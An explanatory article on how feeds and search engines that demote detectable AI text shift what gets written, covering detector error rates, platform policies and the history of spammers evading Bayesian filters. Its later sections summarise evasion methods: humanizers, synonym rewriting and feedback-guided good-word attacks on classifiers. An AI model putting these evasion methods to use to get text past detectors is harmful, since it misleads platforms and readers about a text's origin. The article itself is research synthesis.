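# How ranking systems that penalise detectable AI text change the text that gets written

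## What does it mean to select for text that a detector misses?

Social media feeds, search engines and other ranking systems determine the order in which people see texts, and so how many people see each one. Language models have made fluent text easy to produce, and some ranking systems now include a detector, a classifier that scores how likely a text is to be machine-written, and show high-scoring text to fewer people. The Next Web reported, for example, that LinkedIn keeps posts it judges to be generic AI filler out of its recommendations but doesn't delete them. Such rules could affect a lot of text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated from a sample of 5.1 million pages that about 24% of crawlable webpages held AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

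When a ranking system penalises text that a detector scores as likely to be AI-written, low-scoring text reaches more people than it otherwise would. Writers imitate text that finds an audience, so low-scoring text becomes more common. This effect is called selection pressure: text with some property spreads because a system gives it more reach. But text can score low because a person wrote it, because a model wrote it unusually well, or because someone altered machine text until the score dropped.

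### From a score to an audience

*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how most feeds rank posts mainly by predicted engagement. For each post that could appear, an algorithm estimates how likely the user is to like it, comment on it, share it or keep watching, and the platform sorts the posts by that estimate. The order matters because few people reach the bottom. Instagram reported that its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016. Attention is therefore very uneven, and on TikTok the top 20% of an account's videos get 76% of its views.

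Demotion means showing an item to fewer people or ranking it lower, without removing it. A small increase in demotion can greatly reduce an item's reach. Narayanan simulated a network in which users who see a post may pass it on. Cutting the chance of seeing the post by 10% hardly changed its reach, but a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold because the post never got past the poster's immediate network. The exact figures depend on the simulation, but a similarly disproportionate effect is plausible in real feeds. Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop* describes a similar outcome on LinkedIn, where demoted posts often go no further than the poster's first-degree contacts.

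The detector supplies a number. Pangram, a commercial detector used in much of the recent research, splits a text into segments, gives each an AI probability, and then produces an overall score and a label, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). Its competitor GPTZero estimates the probabilities that a text is human, AI-written or mixed, and returns the most likely class with a confidence level. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) warns that nobody has independently established that a detector's percentage matches the proportion of machine-written text, so "80% AI" may not mean that a machine wrote four-fifths of the text.

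A threshold turns the detector's score into a decision. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) writes the rule as F(z) = 1[z₁ > ν], where z is a list of numbers describing the text, z₁ is the one attribute the detector measures, and ν is the threshold. If z₁ exceeds ν, the detector flags the text and the author is penalised, which in a feed means losing reach. In the model, quality depends on all the numbers in z, so most of a text's quality can come from attributes the detector doesn't measure.

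### Two kinds of error

The catch rate is the share of machine-written texts that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. Raising the detector's threshold lowers both, so an operator who wants to spare human writers has to let more machine text through. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) point out in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* that vendors usually favour a low false positive rate. Their detectors may therefore miss a lot of machine text.

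To illustrate the trade, suppose machines wrote 2,400 of 10,000 posts, roughly the share that Visokay and colleagues found for webpages. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Nakajima and Mizuno measured error rates that can be applied to these posts. They had 23 versions of language models rewrite scientific abstracts that predate ChatGPT, then ran Pangram on 400 rewrites per version and 5,000 human originals. Pangram flagged one of the originals, and it missed 6.5% of the rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. They also built a stricter screen from 23 detectors of their own, one for each model version, which flags a text if any of them does.

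| Screen, and the model behind the machine posts | Machine posts flagged | Machine posts missed | Human posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, GPT-5 | 2,244 | 156 | 1 or 2 |
| Pangram, Muse-Glimmer | 486 | 1,914 | 1 or 2 |
| 23 combined detectors, Muse-Glimmer | 2,366 | 34 | 904 |

Rates measured on abstracts will not carry over exactly to posts. Still, the same product at the same setting catches nearly all the machine text or misses four-fifths of it, depending on which model people use. The combined screen closes that gap, but it also demotes 904 posts that people wrote themselves.

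A single accuracy figure is not enough to fill in a row of this table. LinkedIn reports 94% accuracy in its early tests, but The Next Web notes that the company shared no data on false positives. For these 10,000 posts, 94% accuracy means 600 mistakes. If all 600 are missed machine posts, the catch rate is 75% and no human posts are penalised. If all 600 are human posts, the catch rate is 100% and about 8% of human posts are penalised.

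### Machine origin, detectability and quality

Machine origin is a fact about how a text was produced. Detectability is how strongly the text triggers a given detector. Quality is what the text is worth to a reader. People who argue about AI writing often confuse these, partly because in easy cases the detectable texts are the machine-written ones. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), for example, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 unedited machine texts, and both classified all 400 correctly.

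Detectors disagree more on harder material. On 1,000 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled, half as AI and half as human, GPTZero agreed 88.2% of the time, and most of the disagreements were articles that only Pangram called AI. Editing affects detectability more than the choice of detector does. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a model polish 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished versions of older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. They then ran all their machine rewrites, including abstracts that the model had written afresh from the article, through a humanizer, a commercial tool that rewrites machine text to lower its detector score. Fewer than 4% of the results were still flagged, even though software had altered the text further. Karr and colleagues did not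 check whether the humanized text kept its meaning.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) provides the best evidence on quality. Graduates of creative writing programmes and several language models wrote short excerpts in the styles of 50 celebrated authors, and readers compared them blind. When the models worked from a prompt alone, Pangram flagged 97% of their excerpts, and readers with the same training as the writers strongly preferred the human versions. The researchers then fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on each author's complete works. Pangram flagged only 3% of the new excerpts, although they were still machine-written, and those same readers now preferred them for writing quality about 58% of the time. This seems to be partly because fine-tuning removed clichés, which had both put readers off and marked the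 text as machine-made.

Text that is harder to detect is not always better. Every's *I Tried the AI Model Built to Fix AI Writing* (2026) reviewed a model that a new lab had trained to avoid the sameness of AI prose, and found its writing less predictable but not necessarily better. Human readers' suspicion of AI can also outweigh the quality of the text. Isley and colleagues studied nearly 7,500 applications to a master's programme and found that AI had improved the essays. Yet each AI-written essay was associated with a 2.6-point lower chance of admission after they adjusted for essay quality and the rest of the application. The programme banned AI use but ran no detector, so the penalty probably came from readers who recognised the style. In a separate experiment, admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they believed were AI-written, even after adjustment for quality.

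Origin itself hides another distinction, which Jessica Hullman, in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (2026), puts at the centre of her case: who strung the words together is a different matter from who controlled the ideas. She imagines a conference that screens papers from three types of author. Type A authors have their own ideas and do much of the writing. Type B authors leave most of the thinking and the writing to AI. Type C authors have their own ideas and get AI to write them up. The conference wants to stop only type B. If the detector has catch rate β and false positive rate α, and p stands for each type's share of authors, then

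P(B | flagged) = βp_B / (αp_A + βp_B + βp_C).

With α close to zero and β close to one, this reduces to p_B / (p_B + p_C). The result no longer depends on the detector's accuracy, so a perfect detector would do no better. Suppose A and B each make up 40% of authors and C makes up 20%, shares that Hullman offers as guesses. A flagged paper then comes from a type B author with probability two-thirds. If wrongly rejecting a good paper is twice as bad as passing a bad one, two-thirds is also the threshold for rejection. If five percentage points moved from A to C, the probability would fall to 0.62, too low to reject a paper on the flag alone. Demotion is milder than rejection, so its threshold is lower. If wrongly demoting a good paper is as bad as passing a bad one, demotion is justified at any probability above one-half.

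In a footnote she mentions a type D, authors who take their ideas from AI and get the text past the detector, and sets them aside as much less likely. Setting them aside is reasonable for a single round of submissions, but it becomes less safe with each further round because the screen rewards type D authors.

### Three channels of selection

The most direct effect of the penalty occurs even if nobody changes their behaviour. Detectable items reach fewer readers, so text that the detector missed makes up a larger share of what people see.

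Writers also adapt, by copying text that keeps its audience or by paying for help. Humanizer companies sell mainly to students, and some sell to search marketers who publish AI-written blog posts by the hundred, according to *DAMAGE* (2025). This is evasion, which means changing a text, or the system that writes it, so that a fixed classifier no longer flags it. People who write their own prose adapt too. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) quotes a writer who now avoids em dashes because readers take them for a sign of AI. Hullman expects this from any proxy, since avoiding em dashes takes effort and doesn't improve the thinking behind a paper, but for now she considers the flood of careless AI papers a bigger threat. It is unclear how common deliberate adaptation is. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) finds many controlled experiments in which people defeat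 a detection signal, but little direct evidence from real scholarly publishing after a policy came in.

Finally, developers train generators that produce fewer telltale signs. Their motive may have nothing to do with ranking. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT's overuse of em dashes was under control, and heise online's *Sam Altman* presents this as a fix for users who found the habit embarrassing. Detectability can even fall by accident. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on each company's earlier models and tested them on the next release. For Meta, the detectors caught more than 99% of the AI text just before the change of generation and 3.8% just after it. The failures followed shifts in vocabulary, and nothing in the study suggests that Meta was trying to beat detectors. Such accidents supply variation, and selection begins once writers prefer the new model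 because its text keeps more readers, or once developers notice that preference.

### A hypothetical calculation

A hypothetical example shows how quickly selection could favour evasive text. Suppose that demotion removes 80% of a flagged post's reach, and that a detector catches 94% of ordinary machine text and 30% of evasive machine text. On average, a post keeps 1 − 0.8 × catch rate of its reach, which is 0.248 for ordinary machine text and 0.76 for evasive text. The share that evasive text keeps is about 3.06 times as large.

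Now let the mix of machine text in each round follow the reach that each kind won in the round before. If p is the evasive share, the next share is

p′ = 0.76p / (0.76p + 0.248(1 − p)),

so the odds of evasive against ordinary text multiply by 3.06 every round. Starting from 1%, the evasive share goes to 3%, 9%, 23%, 47% and then 73% after the fifth round. For the first two rounds almost nothing seems to happen, and an operator who looked only then might conclude that evasion was a fringe problem.

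The example leaves out the effort and expense of evading detection, which in practice decide whether many writers bother. It also assumes the detector stays the same. If the operator retrained it after the fourth round and it then caught both kinds of text equally often, evasive text would lose its advantage and its share would stay at 47% until somebody found a new way to evade the detector.

The largest omission is the writers who stop using AI. With a false positive rate of 1%, human text keeps 0.992 of its reach under this rule, more than either kind of machine text. If machines wrote 24% of all posts at the start, and each kind of text then grew or shrank in proportion to its reach, machine text would fall to about 0.2% of posts after four rounds, and nearly half of that would be evasive. The shift will not be this complete on a real platform, because writing by hand takes time and a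 model can fill any gap within minutes. How many writers return to their own prose, and how many disguise machine text instead, depends on the time, effort and money each option takes.

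## Which platforms and search engines demote AI text?

Few platforms openly demote text for looking machine-made. LinkedIn is the clearest example of one that does. Google says it judges pages by their quality, regardless of how they were produced. Substack offers readers a detector, and the strictest new rules, at Meta and Snapchat, cover images, audio and video. Most of these measures target problems such as emptiness, mass production or concealment, rather than machine origin itself. The target affects what a writer can gain by changing a text.

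### LinkedIn's rule against generic posts

On 20 May 2026 LinkedIn announced that it would limit the spread of generic content that appears AI-generated. Laura Lorenzetti, a LinkedIn vice president, told Entrepreneur that members were posting 14% more than a year earlier, and she linked the rise to AI. The company is also targeting automated comments, tools that post at scale, and videos that hold attention without offering anything, such as footage of construction accidents with stock advice on workplace safety. According to The Next Web, one target is the formula "it's not X, it's Y".

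LinkedIn trains its classifier on posts that editors have labelled as generic or original. The editors label thousands of posts using detailed definitions of low and high quality, and usually several people review each one. The trained models then look for the same patterns across the site. The labels describe how original a post is, not who or what wrote it, so an editor could mark a string of platitudes written by a person as generic, or a machine-written post that made a fresh point as original. The system therefore detects machine text only to the extent that such text is generic. This fits LinkedIn's stated policy, which permits AI-assisted writing as long as the post has a perspective of its own.

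Under this rule, writers who want reach have to add substance only if the models have learned from the editors to recognise it. If the models mostly recognise surface habits, a writer can regain reach by deleting the "not X" formula from a post and leaving it as empty as before.

LinkedIn has published too little to show what the 94% figure from its early tests means, and it gave no false positive data with it. The figure may be overall accuracy. It could also mean that the system caught 94% of generic posts, in which case it might wrongly flag any number of original ones, or that 94% of the posts it flagged were generic, in which case it might miss most generic posts. On every reading, the figure measures agreement with the editors' idea of generic writing, so it can't be converted into a catch rate for machine text.

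Demoting AI text could affect a large share of LinkedIn's posts. Fortune's *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Pangram had flagged 40% of the site's long posts and 30% of its short ones as fully AI-generated. LinkedIn says it blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts a day. Because people using automated tools comment faster and more often than other members, its comment classifiers use the pattern and volume of posting, which rewording doesn't hide, as well as the words.

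On 30 July LinkedIn added a "Seems like AI slop" option to the menu on each post. Hari Srinivasan, its chief product officer, said slop is hard to define and the definition changes, so the company will use members' reports to tune its models. The reports should help the classifier detect new patterns in AI text. They will also train it on what readers take for AI, including human writing that resembles it. Srinivasan added that the tool would notify authors when a post sounds inauthentic. An author who gets that message could rethink the post or just reword it to sound less like AI.

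LinkedIn also replaced its own "enhance your post" tool with a proofreader meant to preserve the author's voice. The old tool had produced some of the uniform prose that LinkedIn was now trying to limit.

### Google's rule against mass-produced pages

A few months after ChatGPT appeared, Google (2023) proposed to deal with poor AI text by rewarding quality rather than banning AI text. It had responded the same way to an earlier wave of poor pages written by people, and argued that a ban on human writing would have been unreasonable. Using automation mainly to manipulate rankings would still count as spam.

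In March 2024, Google replaced its rule on automatically generated content with a broader one against "scaled content abuse" (Google, 2024). Its current spam policies define this as generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users, "no matter how it's created". Examples include using generative AI to produce many pages that add no value, stitching together other sites' content, and running several sites to hide the scale of the operation. Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google finds them with automated systems and, where necessary, human reviewers.

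Google gives similar instructions to the people it pays to rate search results, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Generative AI Mentions In Google's Search Quality Rater Guidelines*. Raters should give the lowest rating when they strongly suspect scaled content abuse after looking at several pages of a site, even if they can't tell whether AI produced the pages. These ratings help Google evaluate its ranking systems but don't directly influence any site's rank.

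Google's spam policy allows a useful page written by a model but prohibits ten thousand worthless pages even if people wrote them by hand. A detector that reads one page at a time can't tell whether a page breaks this policy, because that depends on how many pages there are and why they were made. The policy leaves open how the ranking systems recognise spam, so Google could use a detector's score as one sign of mass production without contradicting anything it has published.

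Outsiders looked for such a detector in Google's August 2026 spam update, which ran from 18 to 21 August. Google issues these updates to catch spam that its ordinary ranking has let through. It announced no new policy with the August update, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Finishes Rolling Out The August 2026 Spam Update* (2026). Google began another on 24 September, the fourth of the year, and described it as a normal spam update. It would not tell Schwartz what share of searches the September update affected (*Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out*, 2026).

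The most detailed account of the August losses is GSQi's *Google's August 2026 Spam Update* (2026), in which a search consultant examined four anonymous sites that lost much of their Google traffic. A detector scored the text on two of them as almost entirely AI-written. The first had lost its rankings for more than 200,000 search queries, and the second for more than 14,000. But software had also assembled most of the first site's pages from templates, and the second was an automated catalogue of Amazon products with affiliate links, which Google's policies prohibit separately. GSQi reports no AI scores for the other two sites. One had 1.5 million indexed pages, mostly from templates, and the other redirected visitors to riskier sites. The consultant picked all four because they had fallen, so we can't tell from them how many sites full of AI text were unaffected.

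Search Engine Journal's *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* collects anecdotes from site owners about the August update. One observer in Japan thought that fully automated sites had generally dropped, while some sites first built by hand had survived a later switch to automated posting. The same observer knew of a journal that publishes AI-generated articles after human checks and had suffered no penalty. Other owners said that their AI content had gained. Google had recently published a research paper on a system for shutting down networks of mass-generated AI spam, but the paper doesn't show that the August update used it. The anecdotes fit a rule against mass production at least as well as a rule against AI text.

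### Why rankings can't reveal a detector

A larger study comes from Ahrefs, which makes software for search marketers. Law (2026), in *Google Doesn't Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)*, collected the top ten Google results for 100,000 searches in June 2026. About 150,000 of the pages were in Ahrefs' database and had at least 350 words, the minimum for scoring. Ahrefs used its own detector to estimate what percentage of each of these pages was AI-generated. It sells this detector, as Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Results Still Rank Heavily AI-Flagged Pages* points out, and Law acknowledges that the detector makes mistakes and will differ from anything Google might use.

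Law drew a separate sample of roughly 100,000 pages, one per website, to see how many were in Google's index, the set of pages that can appear in search results. He counted a page as indexed if it ranked for at least one keyword, had appeared in results since January, or turned up in a direct search for its address. Some indexed pages meet none of these criteria, so the indexing rates are minimums.

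| Estimated AI text on the page | Share of pages in positions 1 to 3 | Share of pages found in Google's index |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 54.7% | 49.3% |
| 20% to 50% | 27.5% | 43.4% |
| 50% to 80% | 8.8% | 40.7% |
| 80% or more | 9.0% | 40.4% |

Pages that the detector scored as 100% AI text made up 5.3% of the top three positions, so a high score doesn't bar a page from the top. Pages scored at 80% or more took a slightly smaller share of first places (8.4%) than of tenth places (11.7%). The widest gap was in impressions, the number of times a page appears in someone's results. Among about 81,000 pages with traffic data, those scored under 50% received two to three times the impressions of those above it.

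These are correlations, and a search engine without any AI detector could produce them. Page age is one possible cause. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found signs of AI authorship in over a third of pages published after ChatGPT's release. Older pages can hardly contain ChatGPT's prose, and they have had longer to collect links from other sites, which help a page rank. Suppose a fifth of recent pages score 80% or more and no older page does. If 42% of first-place pages and 58.5% of tenth-place pages are recent, heavily flagged pages hold 8.4% of first places and 11.7% of tenth places, exactly the shares Ahrefs found. The age figures are invented, but they show that a modest preference for established pages would be enough to produce those shares.

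Law thinks it more likely that pages with more AI text rank lower because they tend to be worse. They often repeat common knowledge, lack first-hand experience and contain errors, so a system that rewards quality would rank them lower whoever wrote them. He also suggests that rankings may influence AI use, since sites that already do well have less reason to try AI content. Ahrefs didn't measure originality or accuracy, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

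The data can't rule out a detector either. Law sees no sharp cutoff in the rankings and takes this as a sign that there is no binary AI classifier. But the sample contains only top-ten results. If a detector pushed a page from fifth place to fiftieth, the page would drop out of the sample, and the remaining pages could still show a gradual trend. The index figures partly address this problem because they include pages that rank poorly, but an indexed page may still rarely be seen. Demotion, weaker sites and worse writing are all possible explanations for the gap in impressions.

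The results also don't show that Google has become stricter. In a 2025 Ahrefs study of 600,000 pages from the top 20 results, the correlation between AI score and position was 0.011, effectively zero. The 2026 study used a different sample, covered fewer search positions and reported no comparable number. Showing that Google penalises detectability itself would require comparing pages that differ in their detector scores but match in age, links and quality.

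### Scans for readers and penalties for hidden or fully AI media

The newsletter platform Substack lets readers scan text with Pangram's AI detector. Engadget's *Substack is adding an AI detection feature* reports that the tool estimates how much of a text AI wrote, and that it works on any text of more than 100 words published since the launch. Authors also get a space to explain how they use AI. *Is Substack's New AI-Detection Tool Good or Bad for Writers?* reports that authors can turn the scan off for a given post, but readers who then try to scan it see the message "AI detection unavailable".

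It is unclear whether the scores influence Substack's recommendations. Even if they don't, readers who see a high score may unsubscribe or decline to share the post, which shrinks the author's audience. Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram dreams of a slop free future* reports that Chris Best, Substack's chief executive, justified the feature by arguing that readers who have to wonder whether a text is real lose trust in all authors, including those who use AI thoughtfully. Some authors object to the feature. Alice Lemee, a ghostwriter quoted in 404 Media's *Substackers say new AI detection tool is a witch hunt*, warned that one false accusation could damage a writer's reputation almost irreversibly.

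The risk that any one human post will be wrongly flagged seems small. Pangram gives its false positive rate as 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000, according to Net Influencer's *Substack Launches AI-Detection Tools With Pangram to Flag AI Generated Content*, and Nakajima and Mizuno's test on scientific abstracts found a similarly low rate. But readers can scan many posts by a prolific author, which makes at least one false flag more likely, and a public score is visibly linked to the author's name, unlike a quiet loss of reach. Best conceded that the tool can't judge whether a post reflects real human care.

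On 2 December 2026 Meta announced that realistic AI-generated images, video and audio on Facebook and Instagram must be labelled, and that it would limit the reach of any that aren't. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, explains that creators can regain eligibility for recommendations by disclosing the use of AI, or can ask for a review if they think Meta has made a mistake. Accounts that repeatedly break the rule lose that eligibility altogether. Obvious fantasy and lightly edited images need no label.

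The December rule extends earlier ones. Meta had required labels on realistic video and audio but not on images. In May, Instagram introduced an optional "AI creator" label and said it wouldn't affect distribution. It later required accounts that feature an artificial person to carry an "AI-generated profile" label in order to be recommended, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. The December rule does not list text among the media it covers.

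Since 31 July, Snapchat has refused to recommend fully AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its feed of public clips, even when the creator openly labels them. It exempts videos that users edit with Snapchat's own AI tools. The rule gives everyone who makes fully AI-generated videos a reason to hide that they used AI. Under Meta's rule, openly labelled AI videos keep their full reach, so creators have that reason only if the label itself drives viewers away.

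| Platform | What triggers the measure | What follows | Does it cover text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Generic content that appears AI-generated | Little spread beyond the author's network | Yes |
| Google Search | Many low-value pages made to manipulate rankings | Lower rank or removal from results | Yes |
| Substack | A reader asks for a scan | The reader sees an AI score | Yes |
| Meta | Realistic AI media without a label | Limited reach until the creator discloses or wins a review | No |
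| Snapchat | Fully AI-generated video | No recommendation in Spotlight | No |

Technology probably explains part of this pattern. A company that builds an image or video generator can embed a watermark in its output, and Meta's image generator adds an invisible one that survives cropping and screenshots. A platform that finds the watermark has direct evidence of origin. Text is much harder to watermark, so a platform that wants to penalise machine writing has to infer its origin from style. But InternetUA's *Facebook та Instagram каратимуть за прихований ШІ* (2026) reports Meta's admission that its technology for detecting AI media makes mistakes and misses content that needs a label.

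### Ranking systems that favour machine text

Companies that demote AI content often also sell or promote it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in July that the company's image and video generators would greatly expand what people can discover on its platforms.

Search systems may also favour machine text without anyone intending it. *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, a 2024 paper by Sunhao Dai and colleagues, reports this bias in search models that match a query to documents by meaning. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites that paper and tests what happens as machine text accumulates. The researchers took 1,000 queries from a standard search dataset and used Google to find ten web pages for each. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then wrote 20 new articles per query by combining material from those pages.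 The researchers told it to act as a search marketing specialist and work in distinctive keywords. They added the articles one at a time, raising the machine-written share of the pool from zero to two-thirds.

They ranked each pool in two ways. BM25, a long-established formula, scores a document by how often it contains the words of the query, giving rarer words more weight. In the second method, GPT-5-nano reordered the results by relevance. When half the pool was machine-written, machine-written articles took 68% of the top ten places under BM25 and 76% under GPT-5-nano. When they made up two-thirds of the pool, they took about 80% under both methods. In that last round, a machine-written article had roughly a 40% chance of reaching the top ten, and an original page about 20%.

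A second version of the experiment suggests that the rankers had favoured machine text for its relevance rather than its origin. Here the model wrote engaging articles without consulting the web pages and then replaced facts in them with plausible errors. These articles filled only 19% of the top ten under BM25 when they made up two-thirds of the pool, and almost none of it under the language-model ranker. The articles that had ranked well in the first version combined material from several relevant pages, used the right keywords, and were correct more often than the originals (67% against 52%). A model can produce relevant text like this easily and in bulk.

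The experiment is a limited guide to real search engines, because Google also uses links and many other signals. The researchers note that their results still need testing on the live web. But on any platform that adds a detector to a relevance model, the two can still push rankings in opposite directions.

In the hypothetical feed from the previous section, for example, demotion left ordinary machine text with 0.248 of its reach, evasive machine text with 0.76 and human text with 0.992. If a relevance model first doubles the reach of all machine text, which is about the advantage that Yu and colleagues measured, ordinary machine text ends up at 0.50, still well below human text, but evasive machine text rises to 1.52. A writer who cared only about reach would then do best to disguise machine text instead of writing by hand, which was the best choice before the doubling.

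## How did spammers evade and poison Bayesian filters?

Email went through a similar contest in the early 2000s, when many email programs began sorting mail with Bayesian filters, classifiers that learn from examples which words are typical of spam and which of legitimate mail. Spammers disguised, replaced and added words, and some tried to corrupt the examples the filters learned from. Researchers measured how well these methods worked, and archives of spam show which tricks spammers kept using after filters began to detect them.

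### How a naive Bayes filter scores a message

A naive Bayes filter starts with two collections of mail that people have labelled, one of spam and one of legitimate messages. For each word, it calculates the share of messages in each collection that contain the word. If "lenders" appears in 20% of the spam and 1% of the legitimate mail, it is 20 times as common in spam.

To score a new message, the filter multiplies the ratios for all its words, and then multiplies the result by the overall ratio of spam to legitimate mail. This treats every word as a separate piece of evidence. The assumption is naive, because a message that mentions lenders probably mentions mortgages too, but it makes the calculation simple. Adding logarithms gives the same answer as multiplying ratios:

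ln(odds of spam) = ln[P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ ln[P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)].

Every word therefore has a weight. "Lenders" has a weight of ln 20, or about +3.0, and a word twice as common in legitimate mail as in spam has a weight of ln 0.5, or about −0.7.

For example, a message might contain two spam words that weigh +3.0 and +2.0. If spam and legitimate mail arrive in equal amounts, the first term is zero and the total is 5.0, which gives odds of about 148 to 1, or a spam probability of 0.993. A filter that blocks everything above 0.9 will block the message. If the spammer adds six ordinary words that weigh −0.7 each, the total falls to 5.0 − 4.2 = 0.8, a probability of 0.69, and the message reaches the inbox, as it would with only five added words.

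The programmer Paul Graham noted in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that spammers can get past a Bayesian filter in only two ways, by using fewer bad words or by adding more good ones. The recipient can still read the sales pitch when words are added, but the filter counts them like any others because it ignores word order and doesn't measure whether they belong with the rest.

### Disguising and replacing the spam words

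Graham found that spam became easier to catch when spammers misspelled suspicious words to hide them from filters. In his own filter, "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" one of 0.9998. In log-odds those are about 4.2 and 8.5, so the misspelling doubled the word's weight. Legitimate mail sometimes mentions Viagra (Graham's did so unusually often, because he wrote about spam), but it almost never contains "V1agra". A misspelling helps only until the filter has been trained on it, so a spammer has to be nearly the first to use it. Breaking words up with spaces failed for the same reason. A lone letter S in the subject line had a spam probability of 0.9427.

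Most spammers used such tricks anyway. In his talk *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, Graham-Cumming (2004) analysed 28 million spam messages that the security company Sophos had collected between July 2003 and April 2004. About 80% contained some kind of trick. Over those ten months, however, fewer spammers split up words with invisible HTML comments, and more sent messages with no tricks. He concluded that some spammers had realised the tricks gave their messages away.

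Graham thought spammers were likely to get past the filters only by rewriting their messages in less spammy language. "It would take AI to do that," he remarked. Software of the time could insert or misspell words but couldn't rephrase a sales pitch.

Four years later, Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues, in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters* (2007), automated a crude version. Their program looked up each word's spam probability in a filter they had trained, and replaced suspicious words with synonyms from an electronic thesaurus. This can work only if other people's filters give words similar weights, which the researchers thought likely because spammers send the same messages to many people and their vocabulary changes slowly. In 2006, on average, about 80 of the 100 most common words in one month's spam were also among the top 100 in another month's.

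They tested the program on 100 spam messages, after removing most of the header information and undoing any existing disguises by hand.

| Version of the 100 messages | Missed by SpamAssassin | Missed by DSPAM | Missed by Gmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Synonyms | 31 | 53 | 23 |
| Synonyms and lookalike characters | 32 | 56 | 23 |

DSPAM depended heavily on word statistics, and it missed twice as many messages after the rewriting. SpamAssassin's word statistics failed too, and the share of messages that received its highest Bayesian score dropped from 30% to 2%. But SpamAssassin also checked links, which the rewriting didn't change, against lists of addresses known from spam. One listed link could add more than ten points, and a message needed only five to be blocked. Lookalike characters, such as a 1 in place of an i, got at most three more messages through,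 which fits Graham's experience.

The synonyms also damaged the text. "Weight loss" became "weight passing", and "go" could become "locomote". Brand names have no synonyms, and the thesaurus had none for 23% of the words the program tried to replace. Karlberger and colleagues suggested generating several versions and having a person choose the ones that made sense. A language model can rephrase whole sentences without a person choosing among versions, and paid humanizer services now offer this kind of rewriting.

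### Adding good words

A good-word attack adds words typical of legitimate mail to a spam message to lower its spam score. Spammers tried this with random dictionary words, and researchers disagreed about whether it worked. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes a 2004 test in which only 0.04% of spam messages padded with random words got past POPFile, a popular Bayesian filter. *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (Wittel and Wu, 2004) reports a test of common English words on two other filters. With 100 added words, 943 of 1,000 variants of a short spam message passed SpamBayes as legitimate, but none passed CRM114, which looks at sequences of words as well as single ones. Critics objected that the test messages had very little header information, which Bayesian filters normally rely on.

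*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past two filters. Lowd and Meek trained both filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but chooses them to separate spam from legitimate mail as accurately as possible. They set both to flag 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that partly reflects users' labelling mistakes.

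Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained them. Adding the most frequent English words helped, but a spammer would have needed about 850 to 2,100 of them to get past the filters. Picking words that are common in ordinary English but rare in public collections of spam worked better. With the best choice of sources, 112 such words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against the maximum entropy filter.

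Those attackers were guessing, since they never saw how the filter classified anything. Lowd and Meek also simulated attackers who could send test messages and learn which ones the filter blocked.

| What the attacker does | Words needed, naive Bayes | Test messages | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses without feedback | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Uses feedback to find good words | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
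| Uses feedback to find the best words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Feedback matters this much because the words that most affect a filter's verdict depend on the mail that trained it. An attacker who knows only how people generally write can find words that help a little, but will miss many of those that help most. An attacker who needs 112 words gets less than 1% of the required change from each on average, compared with about 11% for one who needs only nine.

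The attacker also needs test messages close to the filter's threshold, because blatant spam stays blocked whatever word is added. Near the threshold, a single word can change whether the message is blocked, which shows whether that word counts for or against it. Thousands of such tests reveal much of what the filter has learned, even if its operator keeps every weight secret.

Feedback also made the more accurate filter the easier one to beat. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on unaltered mail, but it gave some words very large weights. Its strongest good word supplied 63% of what a typical blocked message needed to pass, compared with 13% for naive Bayes, and attackers with feedback could find such words. A detector's accuracy on ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform once people write to evade it.

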